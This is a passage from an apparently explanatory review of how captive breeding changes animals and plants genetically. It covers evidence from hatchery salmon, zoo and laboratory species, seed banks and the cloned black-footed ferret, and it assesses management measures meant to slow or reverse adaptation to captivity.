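The 385 differences are weaker statistical evidence than they appear. When the team randomly shuffled the labels showing which fish had two hatchery parents and which had two wild parents, slightly under 5% of the shuffles produced at least that many differences. This is probably because many genes rise and fall in activity together, so a chance difference in one process can affect hundreds of them. But the 2016 study had already found the same pattern in another river, so chance is unlikely to explain both results.

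Drift also seems an unlikely cause. In the 2016 study, the offspring of hatchery pairs differed from the offspring of wild pairs across the genome no more than the two kinds of mixed family differed from each other. If drift had changed the activity of hundreds of genes, it should have left larger differences elsewhere in the DNA.

Nobody recorded when each parent in the Siletz study returned to the river. If the hatchery and wild parents came from different parts of the run, that alone might make their offspring differ genetically, without any selection in the hatchery. The team thinks this is unlikely because both types of fish return over the same months, and because return date made no difference to the affected genes in the Hood River.

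The results show that one generation in a hatchery produces an inherited difference. Neither study followed the fry into a river, so the results don't show how much of that difference is harmful in the wild.

### Altered marks or altered genes

The two-by-two crosses do not rule out epigenetic marks that pass through both eggs and sperm. If hatchery mothers and fathers both passed on such marks, young with one hatchery parent would receive about half as many as young with two, and the activity of the affected genes could be halfway between that in young with two hatchery parents and that in young with none. The cells that produced the hatchery parents' eggs and sperm were also exposed to the hatchery, so the marks would have to survive only one passage from parent to offspring.

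One result in the 2026 study gives this explanation some support. Of the 385 genes, 290 were more active in the offspring of hatchery fish and 95 were less active. Christie and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggest that hatchery life may weaken a general restraint on gene activity, perhaps through epigenetic marks, or cause a stress response that lasts into the next generation. A change in a few genes that control many others could have the same effect.

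The researchers still consider genetic change the simplest explanation. Epigenetic marks that last for several generations now seem rarer than biologists once thought. Shorter-lasting effects usually arise when a mother and her developing young are exposed to the same conditions, and in the crosses these effects would have appeared as differences between mothers. Other research on coho salmon is mixed. Le Luyer and colleagues reported in 2017 that hatchery rearing altered epigenetic marks, but Leitwein and colleagues found in 2022 that changes in gene activity were only weakly associated with one common type of mark.

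The trade-off among the Hood River's wild broodstock is harder to explain by marks alone. Those parents all grew up in the wild, but those whose young did best in the hatchery had young that did worst in the river. Inherited differences between families would produce this pattern, and selection could act on those differences.

A more direct test would be to follow wild-born descendants for several generations. Epigenetic marks caused by the hatchery should fade even without selection, whereas changed gene frequencies would persist until selection removed the harmful variants. Researchers could also look for genetic variants that become more common between fertilisation and return from the sea.

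### Whether one generation is enough

A large response to selection in a single generation requires heavy losses, which hatchery salmon suffer. The Hood River hatchery released about 17,000 young steelhead from its 2006 broodstock and 26,000 from its 2007 broodstock. In the four years to 2006, between 242 and 535 winter-run hatchery fish a year passed upstream of the dam, so roughly 2% of the released fish return to breed. Losses can be just as heavy in captivity. Among the brook trout that Fraser and colleagues raised in a hatchery, average lifetime success was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean no losses.

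The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If the largest 2% of fish always survived, the selection differential for size would be about 2.4 standard deviations. But much of the mortality must be due to chance. If the real differential is a quarter of that, or 0.6, and heritability is 0.3, the response would be 0.18 standard deviations in one generation. This is three times the response in the antelope herd, but less than a third of the estimate for the Novosibirsk foxes.

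If each standard deviation of change halved a fish's success in the river, a shift of 0.18 standard deviations would lower it by about 12%, close to the 15% deficit of the Hood River's first-generation hatchery fish. But each standard deviation would have to reduce success by about 96% for the same shift to cause a 45% loss. The effect would have to be even stronger for fish with only one hatchery parent, which would inherit half the shift.

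One generation of selection could therefore plausibly cause a measurable inherited loss, but a loss of 40% or more is difficult to explain by selection on a single trait. Several traits may change at once, and parental effects, epigenetic marks or inbreeding may add to the loss. The 45% estimate may also be too high, although similar losses among the Wenatchee's steelhead suggest that it was not due to chance alone.

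Growth is the most likely trait involved, but others may be too. The 2016 study found that many of the affected genes were involved in wound healing, immunity and metabolism. The hatchery parents were raised as juveniles at about one fish per 7 to 11 litres of water, a density at which fish bite each other, wear down their fins and spread disease. Christie and colleagues therefore proposed that the earliest stage of domestication is largely adaptation to crowding.

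The 2026 results point more towards growth, development, metabolism and behaviour. These broad categories cover a large part of the genome. Only five of the genes also appeared in any of five similar studies, although some of those studies did not report gene names. One of the five genes, *ACTN3*, affects fast muscle in humans and is sometimes called the speed gene. Selection for speed may be weaker in tanks, where fish have no predators to escape, but little is known about what the gene does in salmon.

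Fast growth may also reduce survival in some hatcheries. In the populations of Fraser's brook trout where males grew much faster than females, males also died more often. Captivity may therefore favour different traits in different populations, as well as in different species.

Salmon may also adapt unusually quickly. Christie and colleagues list several possible reasons, including large, genetically diverse populations, high fecundity, and a whole-genome duplication about 100 million years ago that left salmon with spare copies of many genes. Their high fecundity lets a population lose nearly all its young and still replace itself, which slow-breeding mammals can't do.

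## What happens in zoo, laboratory and plant collections

Fitness in the wild is harder to measure directly in most captive species than in salmon. In mice, birds and butterflies, researchers have mostly measured a trait that probably matters in the wild, such as wing shape, and then tried to work out whether any change in it was inherited.

| Species | Generations in captivity | What changed | Evidence of inheritance |
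|---|---|---|---|
| Orange-bellied parrot | Varied | Wing shape | None; the change does not depend on captive generations |
| Oldfield mouse | 2, 14 and 35 | Skull shape, response to predators | Suggestive |
| Houbara bustard | Up to 5 | Sperm and egg output | Unclear |
| Delta smelt | Up to about 10 | Flexibility in the timing of maturity | Fairly good |
| Monarch butterfly | Unknown | Direction of autumn flight | Good, but from one commercial stock |
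| Short-lived wild plants | Varied | Seed dormancy | Plausible |

### Changes that captivity makes afresh

The orange-bellied parrot is a critically endangered Australian bird that migrates between Tasmania and the mainland. Captive-bred birds have slightly different wings from wild ones. Stojanovic, Neeman and colleagues found in *Differences in wing shape of captive, critically endangered, migratory Orange-bellied Parrot* that the difference did not depend on how inbred a bird was or how many generations its ancestors had spent in captivity. If selection were changing the wings, the difference should grow over the generations, so something about growing up in an aviary is the more likely cause.

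A change of this kind can still be harmful. Stojanovic (2023), in *Altered wing phenotypes of captive-bred migratory birds lower post-release fitness*, measured 78 captive-bred juveniles before their release and recorded which returned from their first migration. Birds with a wild-type wing, in which one flight feather near the tip was about 1 mm longer, survived at 2.7 times the rate of birds with the captive type. Stojanovic did not alter the feathers experimentally, so a short feather may partly be a sign of another developmental problem.

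More reassuringly, Laura Bussolini and colleagues at the Australian National University found that captive-bred and wild juveniles of the same species were equally likely to survive their first migration (*Study examines survival of the fittest for critically endangered parrot*, 2023). Birds that had been heavy as nestlings did best in both groups. The two findings are compatible, because Stojanovic compared captive-bred birds only with each other. But if altered wings are common and as harmful as they appear, either captive-bred birds have some advantage that offsets the harm, or the comparison with wild birds was too small to detect it.

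Stojanovic also measured museum skins of 16 bird species and found altered wings in captive specimens of four of the species. The birds' histories were unknown, but he chose older specimens, which were less likely to come from lines bred in captivity for many generations.

A study can easily miss such changes, as research on house mice shows. Courtney Jones, Munn and Byrne (2018), in *Effect of captivity on morphology*, compared mice caught on a farm near Sydney with the fourth and fifth captive generations descended from mice caught at the same farm. They found no significant difference in outward form, but the fifth generation had lighter kidneys and spleens than the wild mice. Among females, the fourth generation's organs did not differ significantly from those of wild mice, while the fifth generation's differed from those of both other groups.

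Selection is unlikely to have changed the mice so little over four generations and so much in the fifth. The fifth generation grew up in a different building, and the researchers had used the fourth for breeding before measuring it. Either could affect a mouse's organs. Captive-reared mallards also looked like wild ones but had lighter gizzards, and after release they failed to reach the body condition they needed.

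### Changes that grow over the generations

A change that keeps growing over generations in captivity is a sign of inheritance, but not proof of it. If captivity altered every animal in the same way from birth, animals would look much the same after 30 generations in captivity as after two.

M. Elsbeth McPhee compared oldfield mice from stocks that had been in captivity for 2, 14 and 35 generations. According to a summary by Courtney Jones and colleagues, the size and shape of the skull and lower jaw changed more with more generations in captivity. In a separate experiment, published in 2004, McPhee showed mice a model predator. Mice with a longer captive history were less likely to take cover, and their responses varied more. Relaxed selection would produce this extra variation, because neither recklessness nor excessive caution reduces a caged mouse's chances of surviving and breeding.

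However, this trend is based on only three captive stocks. Each could have drifted in its own direction, and the oldest had the most time to do so. The trend would be more convincing if several stocks of each age had changed in the same way.

Between 1997 and 2017, a breeding centre in Morocco hatched nearly 200,000 chicks of the North African houbara, a desert bird that falconers prize, and released two thirds of them. In *Reproductive performance in houbara bustard is affected by the combined effects*, Rabier, Lesobre and Robert (2021) analysed records of 12,295 breeding birds. In their fitted model, females with five generations of captive ancestry laid 98% more eggs a year than founders. Males displayed on 33% more days, and the number of sperm per ejaculate rose by 33% after a slight initial dip.

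The extra eggs came from more clutches over a longer season, not from bigger clutches. Rabier and colleagues suggest that plentiful food and veterinary care may let birds put more into reproduction, which would be plasticity. They also suggest that selection could act through the centre's use of artificial insemination, because males that produce more sperm may father more chicks even though managers try to equalise family sizes.

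Many of the founders hatched from eggs that staff had collected in the wild, so they too grew up in captivity. Captive rearing alone therefore can't easily explain why later generations laid more. But selection would have had to be strong to produce the whole increase. Females averaged 7.1 eggs a year, with a standard deviation of 5.8. If the average rose from about five eggs to ten over five generations, it rose by roughly 0.17 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.3, the breeder's equation gives a selection differential of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, which is high for a programme meant to give every bird the same number of offspring. Part of the increase probably has another cause, such as better eggs from well-fed captive mothers.

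The evidence for inheritance is better in the delta smelt, a small fish from the San Francisco Estuary that usually lives for about a year. The University of California, Davis has bred a captive population since 2008 and adds wild fish every year, so fish with very different amounts of captive ancestry live in the same hatchery. LaCava, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning*, found that parents with more than six captive generations in their ancestry had 81% more offspring that survived to maturity than parents with the fewest.

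Growing up in a hatchery cannot fully explain the advantage of smelt with the longest captive ancestry. Parents with two to four generations of captive ancestry had also grown up there, and they did no better than the group with fewer than two, which included wild-caught fish. The main weakness of the evidence is that smelt with the longest captive ancestry existed only in the later years. If the staff had become better at raising fish by then, the results would exaggerate the advantage.

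### Abilities that captivity no longer tests

The capacity for plastic change is inherited, and a population can lose it. Smelt have this capacity in how long they take to mature. In the hatchery, fish born in January took a median of 52 weeks, while fish born in May took 45. Late-born fish thus partly caught up with the rest, which in the wild would help them find mates.

Fish born later matured faster, but those with more captive generations in their ancestry made up less of the delay. LaCava and colleagues estimated that each day's delay in birth shortened the time to maturity by almost 0.9 days in fish with one captive generation, but by only about 0.5 days in fish with nine. Their model assumes that this catching up declined steadily, though most of the loss seems to have come in the first few generations. The average age at maturity also rose by 2.2 weeks between 2010 and 2021, but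 about half of this rise may be an artefact, because staff began tagging mature fish earlier in 2010 than in other years.

Early- and late-maturing smelt left similar numbers of offspring in the hatchery, so LaCava and colleagues suggest relaxed selection rather than selection for slow maturation. Staff spawn about the same number of fish each week for three and a half months, so a smelt that matures late can still breed.

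The models of relaxed selection described earlier imply that ten generations is a short time for new mutations to damage a trait. The loss of flexibility would make more sense if flexibility used resources that fish could otherwise put into growth or eggs. LaCava's team raises this possibility, which would make the loss an adaptation to captivity. They did not measure this tradeoff or test whether less flexible fish do worse in the estuary.

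Monarch butterflies bred in captivity have lost a more conspicuous trait, their migratory behaviour. Each autumn, wild monarchs in eastern North America fly thousands of kilometres to Mexico, and those that head the wrong way die without breeding. Commercial breeders keep monarchs all year and sell them for school projects and weddings, so poor navigators can have as many young as good ones. Ayşe Tenger-Trolander and colleagues tested the consequences in a common-garden experiment, published in 2019 and included as a chapter in Tenger-Trolander (2020), *Maintenance and Loss of Migration and Migration-Associated Phenotypes in Monarch Butterflies*.

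Researchers bought monarchs from one breeder, caught others around Chicago, and raised two generations of descendants side by side outdoors. They then tethered each butterfly in a flight simulator, an open-topped cylinder in which it could turn freely, and recorded its heading for ten minutes. In October, the 25 butterflies of mainly wild descent flew almost exactly south on average. Their group vector strength, which ranges from 0 (no shared direction) to 1 (all flying the same way), was 0.65. For the 14 commercial butterflies it was 0.16, not significantly different from random headings.

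This is good evidence of an inherited difference, because both groups and their parents had grown up in the same conditions. Wild monarchs were so scarce that year that the "wild" group had about a quarter commercial ancestry, so the gap between pure stocks might be wider. DNA from 15 of the commercial butterflies showed that their line came from North American monarchs rather than from a non-migratory population elsewhere, so the line probably lost the ability in captivity. It also had reduced genetic diversity, and with only one line to study, the researchers could not tell how much drift contributed to the loss of the ability.

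The loss was incomplete. Commercial females still stopped producing eggs in autumn, another part of preparing to migrate, much as wild ones did. In Tenger-Trolander's later tests, some individuals from the commercial stock repeatedly headed south while others did not. Another breeder's stock may have kept more of the ability, since five of its 720 tagged butterflies released in Texas were found at the wintering sites in Mexico.

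Captivity can also disrupt a monarch's sense of direction within its own lifetime. Wild-type monarchs that the team raised in an indoor chamber with autumn temperatures and day lengths did not fly south in the simulator either. But Wilcox, Newman and colleagues fitted captive-reared monarchs with radio transmitters and reported that they headed south after release, in *Captive-reared migratory monarch butterflies show natural orientation when released in the wild* (2021). Davis disputed this in *Captive-reared migratory monarchs fly in the wrong direction* (2021), objecting among other things that the experiment had no control group. Wilcox and colleagues stood by their conclusion in their reply, *Captive-reared monarchs tracked in the wild show southward migration* (2021), and pointed out that monarchs reared the same way had shown no strong southward tendency in the simulator.

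If they are right, a poor result in the simulator does not always mean that a butterfly would get lost. This would not account for the inherited difference, because the commercial and wild-type butterflies were raised the same way and took the same test. But the commercial ones might still orient themselves correctly once free.

Plants can lose a comparable safeguard, seed dormancy. Many wild plants produce dormant seeds that do not all sprout at the first opportunity, so one late frost or drought cannot kill all of a plant's offspring. A gardener who keeps only the seedlings that appear in the first few weeks unintentionally selects against dormancy. Andreas Ensslin and colleagues reported in 2018 that short-lived wild plants are at high risk of losing seed dormancy when cultivated in botanic gardens.

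Annual plants can go through a generation every year, so a collection a few decades old has had time to evolve. But seed dormancy also depends on the conditions in which the seed ripens, so to show that a loss of dormancy is inherited, researchers need to grow garden and wild plants together for at least one generation and then test the seeds of both.

### Captive-born animals that breed worse

In *A meta-analysis of birth-origin effects on reproduction in diverse captive environments*, Farquharson, Hogg and Grueber (2018) combined 115 comparisons from 44 species, including invertebrates, fish, birds and mammals. Overall, captive-born animals had 42% lower odds of reproductive success in captivity than wild-born ones. For example, if half of the wild-born animals' breeding attempts succeeded, about 37% of the captive-born animals' would. Adaptation to captivity should in time have the opposite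 effect, with captive-born animals breeding better there than wild-born ones.

The average combines very different results. The odds were 77% lower in aquaculture, 32% lower in conservation programmes and 29% lower in research colonies, though the last two figures were not statistically distinguishable from no difference. When the researchers allowed for related species resembling each other, the overall result became less certain, with an interval that just included zero. The clearest deficits were in the quality and survival of offspring, while captive-born animals were not significantly worse in fertility or in the number of young they produced.

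These results are evidence against any simple claim that captive animals quickly come to do well in captivity. They are weaker evidence against the claim that populations adapt over many generations, which the meta-analysis could not test. Two thirds of the studies did not state how many generations the captive-born animals' ancestors had spent in captivity. In aquaculture, where the deficit was largest, about half of the comparisons were with the first captive-born generation.

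That generation may do badly for reasons that have little to do with adaptation. Farquharson and colleagues suggest that animals raised without normal contact with their mothers or peers may neglect their own young. They also point out that wild-born animals have already survived the dangers of early life in the wild, whereas in captivity even weak animals survive to breed. In later generations, inbreeding may lower offspring survival while adaptation raises other parts of fitness.

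Another bias could arise from which animals get counted. Only animals that breed can contribute figures on the survival of their young. Most of the wild-caught otters in Novosibirsk left no descendants, and a comparison of litters would have covered only the few that coped with captivity. Adaptation may act mainly on whether an animal breeds at all, and then comparisons of offspring survival would miss much of it. (Farquharson's team did include the probability of breeding as a separate measure, and captive-born animals showed no significant advantage there.)

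Being born in captivity can lower an animal's reproductive success even while the population slowly adapts genetically. In a hypothetical case, if captive birth lowered success by 40% whatever an animal's genes, and adaptation then raised it by 5% per generation, captive-born animals would still be behind wild-born ones after ten generations and would overtake them in the eleventh. A study of the early generations would find only the deficit, so comparing captive-born with wild-born animals is a poor test of adaptation. A better test compares captive-born animals with few and with many generations of captive ancestry, and in the smelt and the houbara this kind of comparison showed a rise in reproductive success.

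First-generation hatchery steelhead did nearly twice as well as wild fish in captivity, so captive-born animals need not start at a disadvantage in every species. The balance between the harm from captive birth and the gain from selection must therefore vary.

### Why zoo mammals are the hardest case

The best evidence comes from species that breed quickly. Delta smelt went through nine or ten generations in just over a decade. The houbara has a generation time of 7.8 years, and after 24 years of breeding in Morocco, even the birds with the longest captive ancestry had only about five generations of captive ancestors. A houbara programme would need about 270 years to match the 35 generations of the oldest mouse stock, and a programme for a mammal with a generation length of 25 years would need 875.

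Zoos have had only a few generations of captive breeding, so the expected changes are small. The nervous antelope described earlier became calmer by 0.06 standard deviations per generation, or 0.24 after four. A researcher would need about 270 animals in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 standard deviations between them, even if the animals were all unrelated and lived in identical conditions. Many zoo populations are smaller than that in total, and their members are related and live under different keepers.

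The one comparison for Burmese timber elephants in the 2018 meta-analysis shows how uncertain the estimates can be. Captive-born elephants appeared to do better than wild-born ones, but the interval ran from about 60% lower odds of success to odds nearly 90 times higher.

Drift is also hard to rule out, because a zoo species often has only one managed population, and one population isn't enough to tell whether a change was due to chance. To address this, Lacy, Alaks and Walsh (2013), in *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment*, started six populations of white-footed mice from the same 20 wild-caught founders. They bred two populations under each of three protocols for 18 generations. They chose mice partly because protected wildlife populations are usually too small and too short-lived for robust statistics. In a species with a 25-year generation length,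 the same experiment would take 450 years.

A zoo that sees no change in its elephants or apes after three or four generations has therefore learned very little about whether they are adapting to captivity. Selection can still act on each generation of a slow-breeding species, and the strongest selection may already have happened among the captured founders, as with the otters.

For long-lived species, it makes more sense to estimate selection and heritability than to wait for genetic change to appear. Studbooks already record which animals bred and how many of their young survived. If keepers also scored temperament and other traits in every animal, including those that never bred, researchers could estimate the selection differential within one generation. With a large enough pedigree, they could also estimate heritability and use the breeder's equation to calculate the expected change.

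## How breeding programmes slow the change, and whether it reverses

Frankham considers how far a breeding programme can reduce each term in the selection formula: the number of generations, the selection differential, the heritable variation and the effective population size. He adds a fifth measure, bringing in genes from the wild. Some of these measures conflict, and the breeding method zoos use most has done little in experiments to slow adaptation.

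### Fewer generations

Williams and Hoffman reviewed 90 articles on measures to slow genetic adaptation to captivity, and put reducing the number of generations first. They overstate its effect by calling it exponential, since doubling the generations in the formula at most doubles the response to selection. Reducing generations is still the most dependable measure because it limits every kind of genetic change at once.

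Releasing the animals soon would limit their genetic adaptation to captivity, but that is seldom possible while the original threat remains. Otherwise, keepers can slow the change by making each generation longer. If a zoo raised its antelope's generation length from five years to seven, a century in captivity would contain about 14 generations instead of 20. At an effective population size of 50, the herd would become calmer by 0.79 standard deviations over that century instead of 1.09.

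Keepers can delay breeding by separating the sexes or using contraceptives. American zoos have records of contraception in 261 species, but Williams and Hoffman found published evidence that fertility returned afterwards in only 19. Hoofed mammals generally tolerate the drugs well, while carnivores given steroid hormones often develop reproductive disease. White rhinos and African elephants that go too long without a calf tend to have reproductive disorders and shorter breeding lives, whether or not they were given contraceptives. Frankham considers delay impractical for reasons like these, but Williams and Hoffman recommend it for species that live long or have many young. Delay could also select for animals that stay fertile into old age.

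Seed banks can halt breeding altogether by storing plants as seeds. By early 2006 the Millennium Seed Bank, which the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew manage with partners in 18 countries, held seeds of more than 14,000 plant species in cold storage. The method fails for plants whose seeds have no dormancy, including many tropical species. Stored seeds also gradually die off, so curators must occasionally grow a new generation to replace them, and selection can act each time.

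### Frozen cells and the black-footed ferret

Freezing animal cells is harder, and Frankham wrote that it worked for only a small minority of animal species, mostly relatives of domestic ones. Researchers had to develop the technique almost from scratch for each species, he wrote. In Williams and Hoffman's 2009 survey, most of the frozen material was sperm, and only two species, both primates, had frozen eggs. A programme also needs living females of the same species or a close relative to carry the young.

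Using a founder's frozen sperm has much the same effect as bringing in a new animal from the wild. If keepers use it to inseminate a female whose line has been in captivity for ten generations, her young get half their genes from an animal with no captive ancestry. On average, they therefore inherit only half of the change that has built up in her line.

The black-footed ferret is the best-known case of this kind of storage. Biologists thought it extinct until 1981, when a small population turned up near Meeteetse, Wyoming. Disease soon struck, and biologists took the survivors into captivity. Seven founders have since given rise to more than 11,000 kits, according to *Evolving conservation* (vonHoldt, James and colleagues, 2026), and about 650 ferrets are alive today in captivity and the wild. Artificial insemination produced about 140 of the kits, some from sperm frozen for 10 to 20 years.

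Frozen sperm could not preserve the genes of Willa, a female black-footed ferret who died in 1988 and left no descendants in the breeding population, but the Frozen Zoo in San Diego had stored some of her cells. Technicians cloned her by putting the nucleus of a stored cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then transferring the embryo to a surrogate mother. The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in December 2020, and two more, Antonia and Noreen, were born in 2023.

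In 2024 Antonia had three kits, two of which survived. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) announced them as the first offspring of any cloned endangered species from the United States, and said it had no plans to release them. Four more litters in the summer of 2025 added 12 kits (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *A New Generation Begins*). Revive & Restore, a partner in the project, counts 15 ferrets in the breeding population that carry Willa's genes, and calls her the eighth founder (*Five Years Later*).

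Willa's genes spent more than 30 years in a freezer, so they went through no captive selection in that time. But one animal carries at most two versions of each gene, so her clones can restore only a small sample of the genetic variation the species has lost. The clones also have mitochondria from the domestic ferrets that supplied the eggs. Only females pass mitochondria on, so managers can remove the domestic ones by breeding from the clones' male descendants. *Integrating Assisted Reproductive Technologies, Biobanking, and Genomic Rescue for Endangered Wildlife*, a review from November 2026, cautions that cloning is inefficient and can end in lost pregnancies or sick newborns, and that births alone do not prove a lasting genetic contribution.

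Storing frozen cells does not improve the habitat, either. In late August 2026, surveyors searched 4,000 to 5,000 acres around Meeteetse and found no ferrets (Koshmrl, 2026, *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse*). Wildlife managers had returned the species there in 2016. Plague reduced the population to one confirmed animal by 2020, and struck again in 2023 after managers had released 18 more. They suspect that plague and drought caused the latest collapse. Cells frozen in the 1980s are unlikely to help much against plague, because a frozen genome stops evolving entirely. If a wild population evolves resistance to a new disease in the meantime, animals produced from frozen cells will lack it.

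### Equal family sizes

Keepers can also weaken selection by letting every pair contribute the same number of young to the next generation, typically a son and a daughter. A family that thrives in captivity then gains no advantage. Selection can still act among brothers and sisters, for instance if the most nervous calf in each family dies. In a randomly mating population, about half of the additive genetic variation lies between families of full siblings and half within them, so removing selection between families should halve the response to selection.

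Frankham, Manning and colleagues (2000), in *Does equalization of family sizes reduce genetic adaptation to captivity?*, confirmed this in the earlier experiment with fruit flies on copper-laced food. After 25 generations, flies from families of equal size produced 8.8% more offspring per pair on that food than the original population, while flies from families of variable size produced 17.5% more.

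The team then moved both groups to crowded, copper-free conditions that imitated the wild. The flies from variable families were 43% less fit there than the original population, and those from equal families were 38% less fit. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

If adaptation to captivity had caused the whole 43% loss, halving that adaptation should have cut the loss to about 22%. The loss was still 38%, which suggests that most of the harm had another source. Relaxed selection is a good candidate, because equal family sizes also stop selection from removing harmful variants carried by whole families. In a computer simulation that Williams and Hoffman cite, equal family sizes led to higher fitness after 50 generations, but the fly results are more direct evidence.

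Equal family sizes are also hard to achieve. Keepers can't obtain two young from a pair that never mates, so selection on willingness to breed continues. Most young fish survive in captivity, and staff can discard surplus eggs or offspring from larger families, as *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* describes. But if staff discard them very early, the families may become unequal again as the fish grow. Killing surplus young of larger animals is expensive, and many people object to it.

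### Breeding from animals with few relatives

Equal family sizes would preserve any existing imbalance, such as one founder having far more descendants than another. Zoos therefore usually choose breeders by mean kinship. The kinship of two animals is the probability that two copies of the same gene, one picked at random from each animal, descend from the same ancestral copy. It is 0 for unrelated animals, 0.25 for full siblings, and 0.5 for an animal compared with itself (if its parents were unrelated). An animal's mean kinship is its average kinship with the whole population, including itself, according to *Pedigree analysis for the genetic management of group‐living species*.

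Suppose a zoo has four full siblings and one unrelated animal. Each sibling has a mean kinship of (0.5 + 3 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.25, and the unrelated animal has 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. The zoo would prioritise the unrelated animal for breeding because its genes are the rarest. Once the founders are equally represented, prioritising animals with low mean kinship amounts to equalising family sizes.

Lacy and colleagues compared breeding by mean kinship with random mating in their white-footed mice. The method preserved diversity well. The two populations bred this way became inbred more slowly and had effective sizes of 37 and 44, against 28 and 29 under random mating. But they found no evidence that the method slowed adaptation to captivity. Under both methods, the share of pairs that produced a litter rose from less than half to more than 80% within nine generations. The average time from pairing to conception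 fell from about 17 days to 7.

The failures in the early generations probably explain this result. Each mouse had a single assigned partner for up to 70 days, and more than half of the first pairs left no young at all. Breeding by mean kinship couldn't favour those pairs' descendants, because there were none. Lacy's team suggests that the arrangement selected strongly against mice that were choosy about mates. If so, offering each animal several genetically suitable partners might weaken the selection.

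*Inbreeding and selection shape genomic diversity in captive populations*, which used DNA from the same colony, reaches the more favourable conclusion that the method "helps temper adaptation". Both results could be right if the method reduced selection across much of the genome but not selection on willingness to breed.

*Improving species conservation plans under IUCN's One Plan Approach* (Sauve, Hudecki and colleagues) cites a study which found that captive houbara bustards had evolved in gamete production, courtship display and body mass over five generations, despite management by mean kinship. This finding strengthens the case that at least part of the increase in breeding described earlier was inherited.

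Sauve and colleagues recommend that managers combine pedigrees with trait measurements to estimate breeding values, the part of each animal's trait that comes from additive genetic differences. A steady change in the average breeding value would be a sign of evolution, even if the animals looked the same. For instance, good food might hide an inherited trend towards smaller bodies until after release. In some cases, 100 or fewer animals would be enough for this analysis. Managers who found a trend could then look for its cause in the animals' housing or handling.

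Deliberately selecting against the change is riskier. Lacy's team took flipping off cage tops and gnawing the bars as signs of poor adjustment to captivity, so in two other populations they bred from the mice that spent the least time doing either. Flipping nearly disappeared within about five generations, but one population stopped reproducing by the ninth, and reproductive success fell by 29% in the other. Females that flipped more had more and heavier young, for reasons that remain unknown.

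### More natural enclosures

Keepers could also make captivity more like the wild, so that selection favours similar traits in both. Captive populations of the Socorro isopod, a small crustacean, diverged least from the original population, both genetically and in form, where conditions were most natural. Williams and Hoffman recommend this approach for small species, but would leave out predators and drought.

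Frankham thinks recreating wild conditions is mostly impractical for larger animals. Zoos lack the space, and captive breeding succeeds largely because it protects animals from predators and disease. Fully restoring those pressures would bring back many of the deaths that captivity prevents.

### Splitting the population

The remaining terms in the formula are heritable variation and effective population size. A programme can reduce both within separate groups while preserving variation in the species as a whole, but reducing them throughout the species would defeat the programme's purpose.

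Suppose managers divide a population with an effective size of 100 into four isolated groups of 25. After 50 generations, the formula predicts 28% less adaptation in each small group than in the undivided population, because drift has used up more of the variation that selection needs. Each group has lost 64% of its genetic variation. But the groups have lost different variants, so together they retain about 84% of the original variation, compared with 78% in the undivided population. (This assumes that no group dies out and that the groups start out unrelated to one another.)

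Frankham's team kept fruit fly populations of different sizes apart for 50 generations, then pooled the small ones and let them interbreed for eight to ten generations before testing them in simulated wild conditions. Frankham reports that in every comparison, the pooled flies were fitter than those from a single large population of the same total size, and the advantage usually grew with the number of groups. The delay before testing makes the result more convincing, because crosses between inbred groups often do unusually well in the first generation.

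Many mammals could not survive so much inbreeding. Williams and Hoffman suggest moving about one animal between groups every one or two generations, which limits inbreeding while keeping the groups distinct. Animals would also make fewer journeys than under the usual practice of managing all zoos' animals as one population, which would cut costs and the risk of spreading disease.

Crossing groups does not undo every change. When Lacy and colleagues crossed their replicate mouse populations, litter size, survival and weaning weight recovered from the small declines that inbreeding had caused, although only the gain in weight was statistically clear. The mice continued to breed as quickly and readily as before. A cross can hide harmful recessive variants that differ between groups, but it does not remove additive changes that the groups share. Groups kept in similar cages are likely to share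 such changes.

### Wild breeders

If the wild population still exists, managers can keep taking breeders from it. If a share m of the breeders comes from the wild in each generation, and the response to captive selection is R, the captive population's average settles at a distance of R/m from the wild average, provided that m and R stay constant and the wild population does not change. The antelope, with a response of 0.06 standard deviations, would settle 0.6 standard deviations away if a tenth of the breeders were wild, and 0.24 away if a quarter were. Without wild breeders, the predicted change in a large herd is several standard deviations over 100 generations.

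Few threatened species can spare wild animals for captive breeding. Of 148 species with international studbooks, only four received any animals from the wild in 2005 and 2006. Hatcheries can bring in wild fish more easily because their wild populations are often larger, but this does not prevent selection on the fish currently in the hatchery. Williams and Hoffman describe a chinook programme that used only wild-born broodstock and still saw smaller bodies and a shift in the age or season of maturity, though the researchers couldn't separate genetic from environmental causes. Where hatchery fish also spawn in the river, the wild population may change too, which makes wild fish less useful for countering adaptation to captivity. Lynch and O'Hely modelled this two-way exchange.

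### Whether selection in the wild can undo the change

The best evidence of reversal comes from Frankham's largest fruit-fly populations, which had an effective size of 500. After 50 generations in captivity, their fitness in simulated wild conditions was 14% of that of wild flies. Frankham reports that it rose to 70% after 12 generations in those conditions. The flies regained fitness nearly three times as fast as they had lost it. Selection in the crowded bottles was strong, and these large populations had lost little variation to drift, so many of the variants that wild flies need were probably still present.

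A population of vertebrates might not survive long enough to recover in this way. Lynch and O'Hely estimate that adults of many species leave at most four adult offspring, and a stable population needs two. At 14% of wild fitness, each adult would leave 0.56. If fitness then rose as fast as it did in the flies, by about 14% per generation, the population would need roughly ten generations before it could replace itself. By then, 10,000 released animals would have fallen to about a dozen, and a population that small would have lost much of the variation it needed to recover further. Managers could keep the numbers up with more releases, but each release would bring back some of the variants that selection was removing.

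Reversal is a realistic hope when the initial loss is moderate. Frankham notes that repeated releases of domestic rabbits in Australia failed before wild rabbits established themselves there and became a plague. But horses and pigs do well when feral, so a long history of domestication does not always prevent a return to the wild.

Selection cannot restore a variant that has disappeared. The same mutation might occur again, but that could take a very long time. Otherwise the variant has to come from another captive group, surviving wild animals or frozen cells. The seven founders of the ferret population carried at most 14 versions of any gene, so the rest of the species' former variation was lost before captive breeding began. A released population may also regain its fitness through different variants from the ones it lost, in which case it could live in the wild again but would not be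 genetically the same as before.

The wild environment may also change while a species is in captivity. For species that spend 100 to 200 years in captivity, Frankham recommends crossing all the captive groups before release, so that the new population has as much genetic variation as possible for adapting to the new conditions. He knew of no experiment that had tested this.

### When to release

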